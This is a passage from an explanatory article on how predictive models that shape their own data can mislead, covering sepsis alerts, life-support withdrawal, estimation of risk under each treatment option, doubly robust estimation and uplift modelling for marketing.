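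Searching for the optimal model instead of a stable one wouldn't solve this, because Perdomo and colleagues define both stability and optimality by prediction error, which doesn't measure how many patients live. With the made-up figures above, the lowest possible average squared error is 0.24 when everyone gets radiotherapy and 0.20 after the centre withdraws it from patients with fast-growing tumours, so the harmful policy makes survival easier to predict.

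Researchers are still working out how retraining behaves when a model strongly influences its data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) approaches the question by assuming that some part of the outcome, however small, does not depend on the model. The cancer centre's problem, though, is that its records are missing information, and a guarantee that retraining will stabilise doesn't supply it.

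### Withdrawal of life support

Intensive care provides a serious real example of self-fulfilling predictions. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patients then die, so the predictions appear correct whether or not they could have recovered.

Suppose a test predicts a poor outcome for 100 patients, 10 of whom would recover with continued life support. If doctors withdraw support from all 100, everyone dies and the test appears perfect. If they withdraw it from a random half, about 5 of the 100 recover, and the test's error rate appears to be 5% when it is really 10%. Counting only the patients who stayed on support would give the correct rate in this case. In practice, doctors and families don't choose at random, and the patients who stay on support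 may have had better chances to begin with.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from predictions that change only how it comes about, as when a patient would have died anyway. An individual patient's records look the same in either case, so nobody can simply count the mistaken withdrawals of treatment. The argument for taking these mistakes seriously therefore rests more on logic than on any measured error rate.

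Deciding who gets a scarce treatment can create the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant might fall below that line. Without ECMO, their survival might get worse, and if the technology improved enough to help them, the hospital wouldn't find out.

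*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This would reduce circular evidence, but it requires records of which predictions the doctors saw. Another problem is that patients treated despite a poor prognosis are probably not typical.

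### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, the medical records software company Epic Systems released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with Epic's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the difference to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. Raji and colleagues note that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis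 of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) later pooled three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUC after deployment could, in principle, mean that doctors were using a model successfully to prevent bad outcomes. A later study gives a less flattering explanation. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They calculated the AUC three times, each time using only the predictions made before a certain point:

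| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Also before any sign that staff were responding to sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The model could therefore get much of its apparent accuracy from evidence that doctors already suspected sepsis. An alert at that point may be correct, but it gives the doctor no new information and is unlikely to change the treatment.

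The figure of 0.47 may understate how well the model predicted sepsis early on. Less information is available early in a stay. The researchers also gave each stay its highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis usually reached the cut-off within hours, while the other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours, so the model may have had more time to give them a high score by chance. Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence of the model's positive impact on patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That is the right kind of evidence, since a model with a modest AUC could still improve care.

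Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only predictions made before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's range fell slightly, to 0.80–0.90. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

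The new version was already sending alerts during this test, which could have affected the results. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to do both could therefore help get the patient counted as a sepsis case, which would make the alert look correct. But if an alert led to early treatment that prevented organ damage, it could look wrong.

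The researchers acknowledge the first problem and note that the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version was introduced. This is only partly reassuring, because the hospitals were already using alerts from the original version. The comparison may also favour the new version, since only its alerts could influence staff while the original ran silently. The new version is probably better, given the large improvement before staff suspected sepsis, but the study was not designed to measure whether it saves lives.

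### What to monitor instead

Van Amsterdam and colleagues report that American and European medical regulators' guidance on monitoring AI models focuses mostly on predictive performance. They argue that hospitals should give priority to monitoring changes in treatment and patients' outcomes. In the cancer centre, a table of treatment and survival by tumour type would show that patients with fast-growing tumours were no longer receiving radiotherapy and were dying sooner.

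Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can still mislead, because other policies may have changed at the same time or outcomes may already have been improving. The researchers prefer a trial that randomises access to the model, like the one Cooper and colleagues proposed for pneumonia. But if the hospital later retrains the model and the new version changes who gets treated, the trial's result may no longer apply. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave open how a hospital could plan safe updates.

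## When is a prediction enough to decide?

Some decisions need only a prediction. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a cloudy day with a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. An umbrella doesn't change the weather and is known to keep people dry, so the first person only needs to know how likely rain is. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain, and a forecast can't show whether it does.

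They express the difference with a derivative. Let π be the payoff, which depends on the action a and the outcome Y:

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂a)

The first term is the direct value of the action when the outcome is Y. An umbrella is useful in the rain and a nuisance otherwise, so choosing well requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the value of any change the action makes to the outcome. It is zero for an umbrella because carrying one doesn't change whether it rains (∂Y/∂a = 0). A rain dance has no direct value, so its value depends entirely on the second term, which contains the dance's causal effect on rain.

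The same distinction determines what past records can test. Rain falls whether or not anyone carries an umbrella, so old weather records can test any rule for carrying one, even a rule nobody has followed. Liu and colleagues explain that this method fails when the decision affects the outcome. The invented hospital can't test its rules this way because intensive care is meant to change who dies.

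The same risk score can be used for decisions that need mainly a prediction and for decisions that depend on the effect of acting. American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. Jail largely prevents both but takes away the defendant's freedom, so a judge considering it mainly needs to know the risk of release. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues treat bail this way in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* and estimate that a model's predictions could help reduce crime. But some courts use the same scores to choose people for supervised release, which can mean anything from electronic monitoring to counselling. Liu and her co-authors describe the evidence that it works as mixed, so that decision depends mainly on its effect. Even the decision to jail someone depends partly on effects, since jail may make people more likely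 to offend later.

### Hip and knee replacements

*Prediction Policy Problems* uses joint replacement as its main example. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards gets the pain without the benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues used the insurance claims of 98,090 older Americans who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. They trained a model on two-thirds of these patients to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery.

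Only 4.2% of all the patients died in that period, but 24.2% of the riskiest tenth did. Nationally, the researchers calculate, giving those patients' operations to eligible people at lower risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for patients who would benefit. By their count, it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. (For the riskiest 1%, they write in the text that 56% died, but their table has 43.5%. The table is probably right, because it fits their statement that this group had 10% of the futile operations.)

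This is close to an umbrella problem, but it depends on several assumptions. The operation must not affect the deaths that the model predicts. Surgery can kill, so the researchers excluded deaths in the first month, but complications could still cause later ones. Patients who survive must also benefit about equally, whatever their predicted risk. The researchers found that riskier patients hadn't had noticeably more doctor's visits, physiotherapy or joint injections, which suggests similar need before surgery but doesn't show how much relief they got afterwards.

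They also acknowledge that some operations may have been urgent, for example after a fracture. Patients with a broken hip can't wait a year to see whether they survive, and they are often frail, so they could make up a good part of the riskiest group. The model can probably identify poor candidates for elective surgery, but the savings are less certain.

### When risk and benefit give the same order

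Most treatments are meant to change the predicted outcome, but ranking people by untreated risk can still give the same order as ranking them by benefit.

If people already know how a treatment changes risk for people at each level of untreated risk, they only need to predict the untreated risk. Jailing defendants before trial roughly fits this case, because it removes nearly all the risk that they will miss a court date.

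Another case is a treatment that removes the same proportion of everyone's risk:

benefit = k × untreated risk

Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter for every patient. That lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by 1 point, so patients at higher risk gain more. A doctor with a limited supply can therefore rank patients by their untreated risk without knowing how much the drug reduces it. The doctor does need to know the size of the reduction when there is plenty of the drug, in order to decide which patients gain enough to be treated. If the side effects make the drug worth giving only when it lowers risk by at least 2 points, the cut-off is an untreated risk of 8%.

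The proportion of risk removed doesn't have to be the same for every patient, as long as the benefit rises with untreated risk. In the invented hospital, intensive care removes 76% of the risk for asthma patients and a third for the others. Ranking by untreated risk still worked there because it put patients in the right order of benefit.

Now suppose there are 1,000 patients at 20% risk, 1,000 at 4%, and 1,000 at 30% whose illness has a different cause, so the drug does nothing for them. With 1,000 courses of the drug, ranking patients by risk gives every course to the third group and saves nobody. A lottery would save about 20 people, and ranking by benefit would save 50.

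A trial's average result wouldn't reveal the problem. If all 3,000 patients took part, the drug would appear to lower the risk of death from 18% to 16%, a cut of one-ninth. A doctor who applied that proportion to everyone would expect the third group's risk to fall by 3.3 percentage points, the most of any group, but the drug doesn't lower that group's risk at all.

These conditions concern untreated risk, while most models predict observed risk. If the treatment removes a proportion k of the risk and the propensity is e(x), then

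observed risk = untreated risk × (1 − k · e(x))

If a drug cuts risk by a quarter, observed risk is at most a quarter below untreated risk. Past treatment can therefore reverse the order of two groups only if their untreated risks are fairly close. The reversal in the invented hospital required a much stronger treatment, which nearly all the asthma patients got. Observed risk is most misleading when a treatment works well and the staff already know whom to give it to.

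Analysts have to check whether benefit rises with risk for each treatment. Liu and her co-authors examined supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, where officials used risk scores to recommend it. The estimated reduction in missed court dates was somewhat larger for people at higher risk, but it also differed considerably by race, so a single risk cut-off did not select the people who would benefit most. They also discuss an American programme that required unemployed people to use job services if a model predicted they would stay on benefits for long. An earlier study found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports that, in an experiment with reminders to renew student aid, targeting the students least likely to file did significantly worse than targeting students by the estimated effect of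 a reminder.

### The right side of the line

Carlos Fernández-Loría and Foster Provost make a different argument for prediction in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*. They point out that a decision often requires knowing only whether the effect is above some threshold. Suppose a firm wants to send an offer to customers whose chance of buying would rise by at least 1 percentage point as a result. For a customer whose true effect is 2 points, an estimate of 6 leads to the right decision and an estimate of 0.9 leads to the wrong one, even though 0.9 is much closer to the truth.

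A biased estimate can therefore be more useful than an unbiased one. Suppose a small experiment gives an unbiased estimate of that customer's effect, with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate will fall below the threshold and lead to the wrong decision 31% of the time. A large set of ordinary records might give an estimate that averages 1.5 because of confounding, with a standard error of 0.25. That estimate would lead to the wrong decision 2% of the time. If confounding lowered the average to 0.8, the firm would make the wrong decision 79% of the time, and more records would make that mistake more likely.

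The firm can't tell from the records which of these situations it is in. Fernández-Loría and Provost recommend testing the resulting decisions with experiments, which usually need far less data than training a good model of effects.

Outcome predictions can serve as a proxy for effects. This may work when outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the purpose is to rank people. In one set of advertising data, a model of who would buy without an ad chose targets better than a model of the ad's effect trained on over six times as much data. But outcome models have done badly at choosing which customers to offer incentives to stay, where the offer can drive some people away.

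*Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues, 2024) suggests correcting a risk score with a small experiment. The simplest correction keeps everyone in the same order and rescales the scores to match the measured effects. It needs little data, but it would leave the patients who don't respond to the drug at the top of the list. More flexible methods can change the order, but they need more experimental data.

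### Choosing between several actions

A prediction may identify who needs help but not what kind of help they need. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with a simple model. Suppose a student stays at college only if they have enough money and enough preparation. The college can fix only one of these problems per student, with either a grant or tutoring.

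Take 1,600 students, a quarter of whom lack money and a quarter of whom lack preparation, independently of each other. Then 300 lack only money, 300 lack only preparation, and 100 lack both. Those 700 will drop out. The table compares three things the college might know when deciding whom to give grants:

| What the college knows | Errors in predicting dropout | Grants given | Students kept |
|---|---|---|---|
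| Exactly who will drop out | 0 | 700 | 300 |
| Who lacks money | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Who lacks only money | 400 | 300 | 300 |

The information that best predicts dropout is the least useful for deciding who should get a grant. Even with a perfect prediction, the college can't tell which students need money and which need tutoring, so it wastes 400 grants on students who need tutoring. If it offered tutoring instead, it would waste 400 places on students who need money.

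A *sufficient action* is a single action that guarantees a good outcome for everyone. The researchers prove that a perfect outcome prediction is the most useful yes-or-no fact to know, whatever the burden of acting, only if such an action exists. Without one, some other yes-or-no fact is more useful, as long as the burden of acting is smaller than the benefit of a good outcome.

The theorem is only a limited objection to using predictions. It assumes that the college knows exactly how money and preparation affect dropout and could measure any combination of them. A prediction can also be useful without being the best possible information. In the example, giving 700 grants to keep 300 students is worthwhile if a grant costs less than three-sevenths of what keeping a student is worth.

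Liu and colleagues suggest homelessness prevention in Los Angeles County as a practical case where prediction may be enough. Researchers there predict who is likely to become homeless so that the county can offer those people substantial financial help. If the money is so effective that differences between people hardly matter, predicting who will become homeless is enough. But someone has to establish that the money works that well, which is a causal question.

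### Need or gain

So far, the aim has been to produce the greatest total benefit. An institution might instead believe it owes help to the people worst off, even if others would gain more. Some guidance on supervised release recommends giving limited resources to the people least likely to succeed without them. American cities applied a similar principle to housing, using a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to score how vulnerable homeless people were.

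Need is a good reason to accept a smaller total benefit, but we still have to estimate effects. In the earlier variation on the invented hospital, intensive care cut the risk of death by 2 percentage points for asthma patients and 4 for the others. A hospital that still put asthma patients first would have to value preventing one death among them at least as much as preventing two among the others. Some people would accept that. But however much weight we give to need, it can't justify giving the drug to the group at 30% risk, because that group doesn't respond to it.

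The argument from need also applies only to decisions about helping people. It doesn't justify electronic monitoring, which restricts people's freedom. Liu and her co-authors insist that anyone who wants closer surveillance of high-risk people should defend it on moral grounds instead of assuming that it is efficient.

If a treatment does little for the people in greatest need, the institution may need a different one. Raji and colleagues suggest more intensive help in such cases.

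### How common are umbrella problems?

Kleinberg and colleagues believe problems like the umbrella are common, and give choosing which restaurants to inspect as an example. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They study systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person. They report finding no problem where people could identify the best intervention without causal modelling.

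Wang and colleagues identified 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including tools for bail, child welfare, hiring and loans. They raise seven objections to such predictions. One is that the predictions can be performative, as when a high bail set because of predicted reoffending makes reoffending more likely. Others are that the available data often measure the wrong thing and that people's futures are hard to predict. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

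Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote *Prediction Policy Problems*, later helped make a broader case for algorithms in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan 2024). The paper estimates the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and finds that each one produces large benefits and pays for itself. It recommends more research and careful evaluation, but does not claim that governments should necessarily expand these systems.

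These positions conflict less than they appear to. Wang and her co-authors ask whether a prediction can identify the best intervention, while Ludwig and his co-authors ask whether using an algorithm is worth its cost. An algorithm can be worth its cost even if its predictions don't identify the best intervention. Wang and her co-authors chose their eight case studies for their importance to people's lives, so the cases can't show how rare umbrella problems are in general. Still, they are right about the burden of proof when an institution doesn't know what its intervention does.

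In their 2026 paper, Raji and colleagues take a middle position, accepting that prediction is often enough, but only when decision-makers know how their actions change outcomes. Otherwise, they want institutions to compare ranking by risk with ranking by benefit and to choose between them openly. They also cite research in which helping more people improved welfare more than predicting better did. In the drug example, doubling the supply to 2,000 courses would save 50 people even with the bad ranking by risk, which is as many as the best ranking saves with 1,000 courses.

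One recommendation for institutions whose past decisions have shaped their records is to predict the outcome under each option separately. Those predictions would remain useful if an institution later changed whom it treats.

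## How can the risk under each option be estimated from records?

Statisticians use the term *prediction under intervention* for estimating a patient's risk under each option separately. In the invented hospital, an asthma patient would get two predictions, a 25% risk of death under ordinary care and a 6% risk under intensive care. A doctor learns more from the two risks than from the benefit alone. Van Geloven and colleagues note in the published version of *The risks of risk assessment* (2025) that one of the risks is sometimes enough. If a patient's untreated risk is very low, they may not need the treatment however well it works.

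Researchers disagree about how many clinical models need to estimate the risk under each option. *From algorithms to action* argues that a model that assumes past treatment decisions will continue can't show what a new treatment policy would do. Replying to a similar argument, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) write in *Precision psychiatry* that calling non-causal models futile or harmful is an overstatement, because their purpose is to predict an outcome, whatever causes it. That is a good defence of a model that helps a patient plan ahead, but not of one a doctor uses to choose a treatment that changes the predicted risk.

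### Treatment that starts after the prediction

The invented hospital's staff choose a treatment once, on arrival. Many real decisions stay open for years, and some patients who are untreated at the time of the prediction start treatment later. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model answers a different question depending on how its developers handle those patients. They used data on 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, they estimated four ten-year risks:

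| Risk over ten years | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Death, if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |
| Death, with transplants as available as before | 43% |
| Death before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |

Only the first is an untreated risk, which is what someone deciding about a transplant needs. The other three assume that new patients will receive transplants as often as similar patients did in the past. The untreated risk is also the hardest to estimate, because doctors decide on transplants partly by watching how patients' health changes. Developers often leave unclear which risk they estimated. For five of 16 models of death on dialysis, the developers did not explain how they had handled transplants.

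Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, measured how much later treatment can distort a model. Using only patients who never start treatment doesn't solve the problem, because their health tends to be the kind that did not decline. Sperrin and colleagues instead estimated each patient's chance of being treated at each point, given their health so far, and used those chances to weight the patients so that treatment no longer depended on changes in health.

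In one simulation, half the patients were on treatment at each of two points, and doctors treated anyone whose predicted risk was above 40%. Under the weighted model, 29.2% of patients qualified for treatment, compared with 2.9% under a model that did not account for treatment and 14.9% under one built from patients who were untreated at the start.

The difference was much smaller in the records of nearly 3 million English patients, 5.7% of whom started statins during the study. The weighted model put 26.2% of them above a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease, compared with 22.6% for a model that ignored later statin use. Statins probably don't explain the whole gap, since the weighted model estimated that they lowered the odds of disease by only about 10%. The weighted model also corrected for patients who left the records early, which the other model did not. *Accounting for time‐dependent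 treatment use when developing a prognostic model* (2019), a review of methods, likewise concludes that ignoring treatment is worse in theory but may make only a modest difference to the models in practice.

Developers can also adjust the model using the treatment's effect from clinical trials. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call this approach pragmatic and promising. The approach requires the treatment to have the same effect in the trials as among the model's patients.

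### Three estimators

Suppose we want to know how many of the invented hospital's 2,000 asthma patients would die if they all received ordinary care. The true answer is 500, but the records show the outcome of ordinary care only for the 100 patients who received it, 25 of whom died.

*Outcome regression* uses the cases that received an option to learn how features predict the outcome, then applies that prediction to everyone. In ordinary care, 25% of the asthma patients died, so the estimate for all 2,000 asthma patients is 500 deaths. For the other 18,000 patients, the rate is 12%, which gives 2,160 deaths. In total, 2,660 of the 20,000 patients would die under ordinary care (13.3%), compared with 1,560 under intensive care (7.8%). The difference of 5.5 percentage points is the true average benefit, which the simple comparison of death rates did not show.

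*Inverse probability weighting* gives extra weight to each case that received the option, so that it also represents similar cases that did not. Only 5% of asthma patients received ordinary care, so each patient who did counts as 1/0.05 = 20 patients. The 25 deaths among them count as 500 deaths among 2,000 asthma patients, a risk of 25%. Among the other patients, 90% received ordinary care, so each patient who did counts as 1/0.9 patients, and the 1,944 deaths among them count as 2,160.

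To see why this works in general, let s be the share of cases with features x that received option a, and let r be their risk under that option. If we count each death among the cases that received the option as 1/s and every other case as 0, the average over all cases with features x is s × r × 1/s = r.

Both methods give the same answer here because patients differ in only one recorded feature. With hundreds of features, analysts have to model the outcomes or the treatment decisions, and either model can be wrong. The *doubly robust estimator* uses both. It starts with the predicted risk m(x) for every case, then uses the weights to correct it for the prediction errors among cases that received the option:

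estimate = average of { m(x) + 1[A = a] · (Y − m(x)) / ŝ(x) }

The term 1[A = a] is 1 for cases that received option a and 0 for the rest, and ŝ(x) is the estimated share that received it. Suppose the outcome model ignores asthma and gives everyone in ordinary care the overall risk of 12.1%. It predicts about 242 deaths among the 2,000 asthma patients and about 12.1 among the 100 of them who received ordinary care, but 25 of those 100 died. The correction counts each of the 12.9 or so additional deaths 20 times, because one in 20 asthma patients received ordinary care. This adds about 258 deaths and brings the total back to 500.

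The table shows the estimated deaths when one or both models ignore asthma:

| | Both models correct | Outcome model ignores asthma | Treatment model ignores asthma | Both ignore asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 500 | 242 | 500 | 242 |
| Weighting | 500 | 500 | 31 | 31 |
| Doubly robust | 500 | 500 | 500 | 257 |

For cases with features x, the average of the doubly robust formula is m + (s/ŝ)(r − m), so its error is

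(m − r) × (1 − s/ŝ)

The first factor is zero if the outcome model is right, and the second is zero if the treatment model is right. Their product is also small when both models are slightly wrong. If the predicted risk is off by 5 percentage points and the second factor is 0.1, the estimate is off by only half a percentage point. But if asthma were missing from the records, both models would be wrong, as in the last column.

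None of these estimators makes up for having only 100 asthma patients in ordinary care. One more death among them would have raised the estimate by 20. With weighting, the problem shows up as very large weights, but an outcome regression with many features can hide it by extrapolating from less similar patients.

### Which features to adjust for

Developers usually choose features that improve prediction, but to estimate the risk under an option, they need features that account for who received it. Adding other features can make the estimate worse. Van Geloven and colleagues give three requirements for a model that includes the treatment as an input. The other features must account for all the confounding, none of them can be a consequence of the treatment, and the way people were selected into the data must not have created a false link between treatment and outcome.

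Suppose the invented hospital also records whether patients develop respiratory failure after treatment begins. Under ordinary care 50% of asthma patients do, and under intensive care 12% do. Under either kind of care, half of the patients with respiratory failure die and nobody else does. Respiratory failure therefore predicts death very well, with an AUC of 0.96 among the asthma patients. But adjusting for it makes intensive care look useless, because intensive care saves lives by preventing respiratory failure, and the adjustment compares only patients who have the same respiratory outcome.

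Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a model based on the records of more than 17 million British adults similarly predicted a lower risk of death from COVID-19 for smokers than for non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so its estimate for smoking probably left out some of the harm. The model's developers warned against interpreting it causally, but van Geloven and colleagues report that French policymakers nearly left smokers out of measures to protect vulnerable people.

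Adjusting for a common effect of the treatment and the outcome can create an association that isn't causal. Suppose the invented hospital audits every death and every intensive care case. Asthma patients who received ordinary care and survived wouldn't be audited, so the risk of death under ordinary care would appear to be 100% among the audited asthma patients, when the true figure is 25%.

Estimates can also mislead when patients are selected by something that both the treatment and another cause of death affect. Several models of patients with heart conditions predicted a lower risk of death for obese patients. Obesity can cause heart conditions, so the patients who weren't obese were more likely to have some other cause, such as a genetic one, which may have been more dangerous. Gaining weight wouldn't remove that danger.

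Restricting the data to people who received one option doesn't remove confounding either. If the PREDICT model of cardiovascular risk were built only from people who weren't taking blood-pressure medication, its estimate of risk without medication would be about as misleadingly low, because those people were probably healthier to begin with. Even so, a review of models for patients on ECMO found that all 58 studies used only patients who had received ECMO, including the 11 that aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

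A different problem arises when doctors use the same model at repeated visits, because it can count the benefit of lower blood pressure twice. Suppose a drug cuts risk by 20%, entirely by lowering blood pressure. A patient with a 15% risk who starts the drug should then have a 12% risk. At the next visit, the model lowers its estimate once for the better blood pressure and again for the drug, giving 9.6%. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, avoid this by continuing to use the blood pressure from before treatment.

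That becomes impractical when many drugs and lifestyle changes affect several risk factors, so the researchers use an ordinary predictive model at the first visit and then add the causal effects of any later changes. They applied their models to 4 million people in Britain. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.5 percentage points in an earlier version that fixed the effects of risk factors at their causal values, and 0.1 in the two-part model. The two-part model still requires developers to know how the risk factors affect one another, and it assumes that two interventions that change a risk factor equally have the same effect on the disease through that factor.

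### Child-welfare calls

Coston and colleagues compared observed risk with untreated risk using more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each record had over 1,000 features, including the allegations and the family's history with county services. The treatment was an investigation, and the outcome was another call about the family within six months. They trained one model on all the calls, to predict observed risk, and another only on calls that staff had not investigated, to predict the risk without an investigation.

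Which model did better depended on the test. The observed-risk model did better against the recorded outcomes. The two models did about equally well on the calls that staff had not investigated. The researchers then used the doubly robust estimator to assess how well each model predicted the risk that all the calls, investigated or not, would have had without an investigation. The untreated-risk model did better on that test, both at ranking the calls and at estimating their risk.

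Recorded outcomes are the wrong test for a model of untreated risk. In the invented hospital, a model that correctly gave asthma patients a 25% risk under ordinary care would seem badly wrong, because only 7% of them died under the care they received. The researchers also compared tests on 100,000 synthetic cases for which they knew both potential outcomes. Testing against recorded outcomes favoured the wrong model, while the doubly robust test came closest to the truth.

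For the real calls, nobody knows what would have happened without the investigations, so the researchers checked whether the models gave high scores to cases in which social workers later removed a child from the home. The observed-risk model's AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the untreated-risk model's was 0.62. Staff were investigating about half of all calls. If they had investigated the half that a model scored highest, they would have missed nearly 50% of the removal cases with the observed-risk model and 27% with the untreated-risk model.

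This check supports the untreated-risk model, but social workers decide whether to remove a child, so the check partly measures whether the model's predictions match their decisions. The doubly robust test also assumes no unmeasured confounding, which Coston and colleagues think is reasonable because the records hold most of the information call workers use.

### Testing predictions for an option that many cases did not receive

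Even when a model predicts the risk under an option correctly, testing it only on people who received that option can give the wrong result. In the invented hospital, the correct risks under ordinary care are 25% for asthma patients and 12% for the others. Across all 20,000 patients, these predictions have an AUC of 0.55. Among the 16,300 who received ordinary care, the AUC is 0.50, because only 100 of them have asthma. Counting each of those 100 patients 20 times restores the original mix and gives the right AUC.

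Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extend this method to treatments that can start or stop over time. To test predictions for "never treated", they follow each patient until treatment starts and ignore what happens afterwards. They then give more weight to untreated patients whose health records up to that point resemble those of patients who started treatment. The weighted data represent a population in which nobody received treatment, so researchers can use them to check calibration and discrimination. Such tests were rare, and according to Keogh and van Geloven, none of the 13 studies in Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, had assessed how well their predictions performed.

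They applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. The outcome was death or removal from the list because of worsening health. The average predicted three-year risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. In the weighted data, both averages were close to the estimated outcomes. The c-index, a version of the AUC that accounts for timing, was 0.749 for predictions without a transplant but only 0.561 for predictions with one. The model was therefore much better at identifying who was likely to get worse while waiting than who would do badly after surgery. The predicted risks after a transplant also varied little, so ranking patients by predicted benefit would probably give much the same order as ranking them by risk without a transplant.

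The weighted tests require the same three conditions as the estimates, and a correct model of who received treatment. Keogh and van Geloven ran simulations that broke these assumptions. The weighted results were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were still closer to the truth than tests using only patients who had followed the strategy. Researchers can't tell from real records how large the bias is. If doctors chose transplant patients for reasons missing from the registry, the predictions and the test could both be wrong in the same direction, and the model would appear to pass.

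## How is the effect estimated for each kind of case?

The simplest way to estimate a treatment effect is to predict the outcome under each option and subtract one prediction from the other. In the invented hospital, the estimated benefit for asthma patients is 25 − 6 = 19 percentage points. But both predictions contain errors that can hide a small effect. Marketers ran into this problem early because the effects they look for are tiny. *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (Radcliffe and Surry, 2011) reports that it is not unusual for 1% of customers to buy a product without a mailing and 1.1% to buy it with one.

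Nicholas Radcliffe and Patrick Surry started working on the problem around 1996. Companies were using "response models" to choose whom to contact. These models are built from records of customers who got a mailing, and they predict who will buy after getting one. They can't distinguish customers who bought because of the mailing from those who would have bought anyway. Discount codes don't solve this, because someone who has already decided to buy will use the code too, and the company then earns less from the sale.

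In 1999 Radcliffe and Surry published an outline of a method for modelling the difference that a mailing makes. Victor Lo of Fidelity Investments published another in 2002. Others at Microsoft, Cingular and Charles Schwab developed their own versions, under names such as "net lift". Secrecy may be one reason for the duplication. Quadstone, the company behind Radcliffe and Surry's software, long treated the details as confidential, according to *Uplift modelling for improved customer targeting*, a case study from the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research.

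### Four kinds of customer

Radcliffe's consultancy divides customers into four kinds in Stochastic Solutions' *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away* (2007). The paper is about phone companies trying to keep customers, but the same division works for sales:

| Kind of customer | Buys if contacted | Buys if not contacted | Effect of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | Yes | No | +1 |
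| Sure thing | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Lost cause | No | No | 0 |
| Sleeping dog | No | Yes | −1 |

Contacting sure things and lost causes wastes money, and contacting sleeping dogs loses sales. Stochastic Solutions' *Customer Savability* gives an example of a sleeping dog. A phone company calls a customer to offer a free handset for extending the contract. The customer learns from the call that the contract has run out, and cancels.

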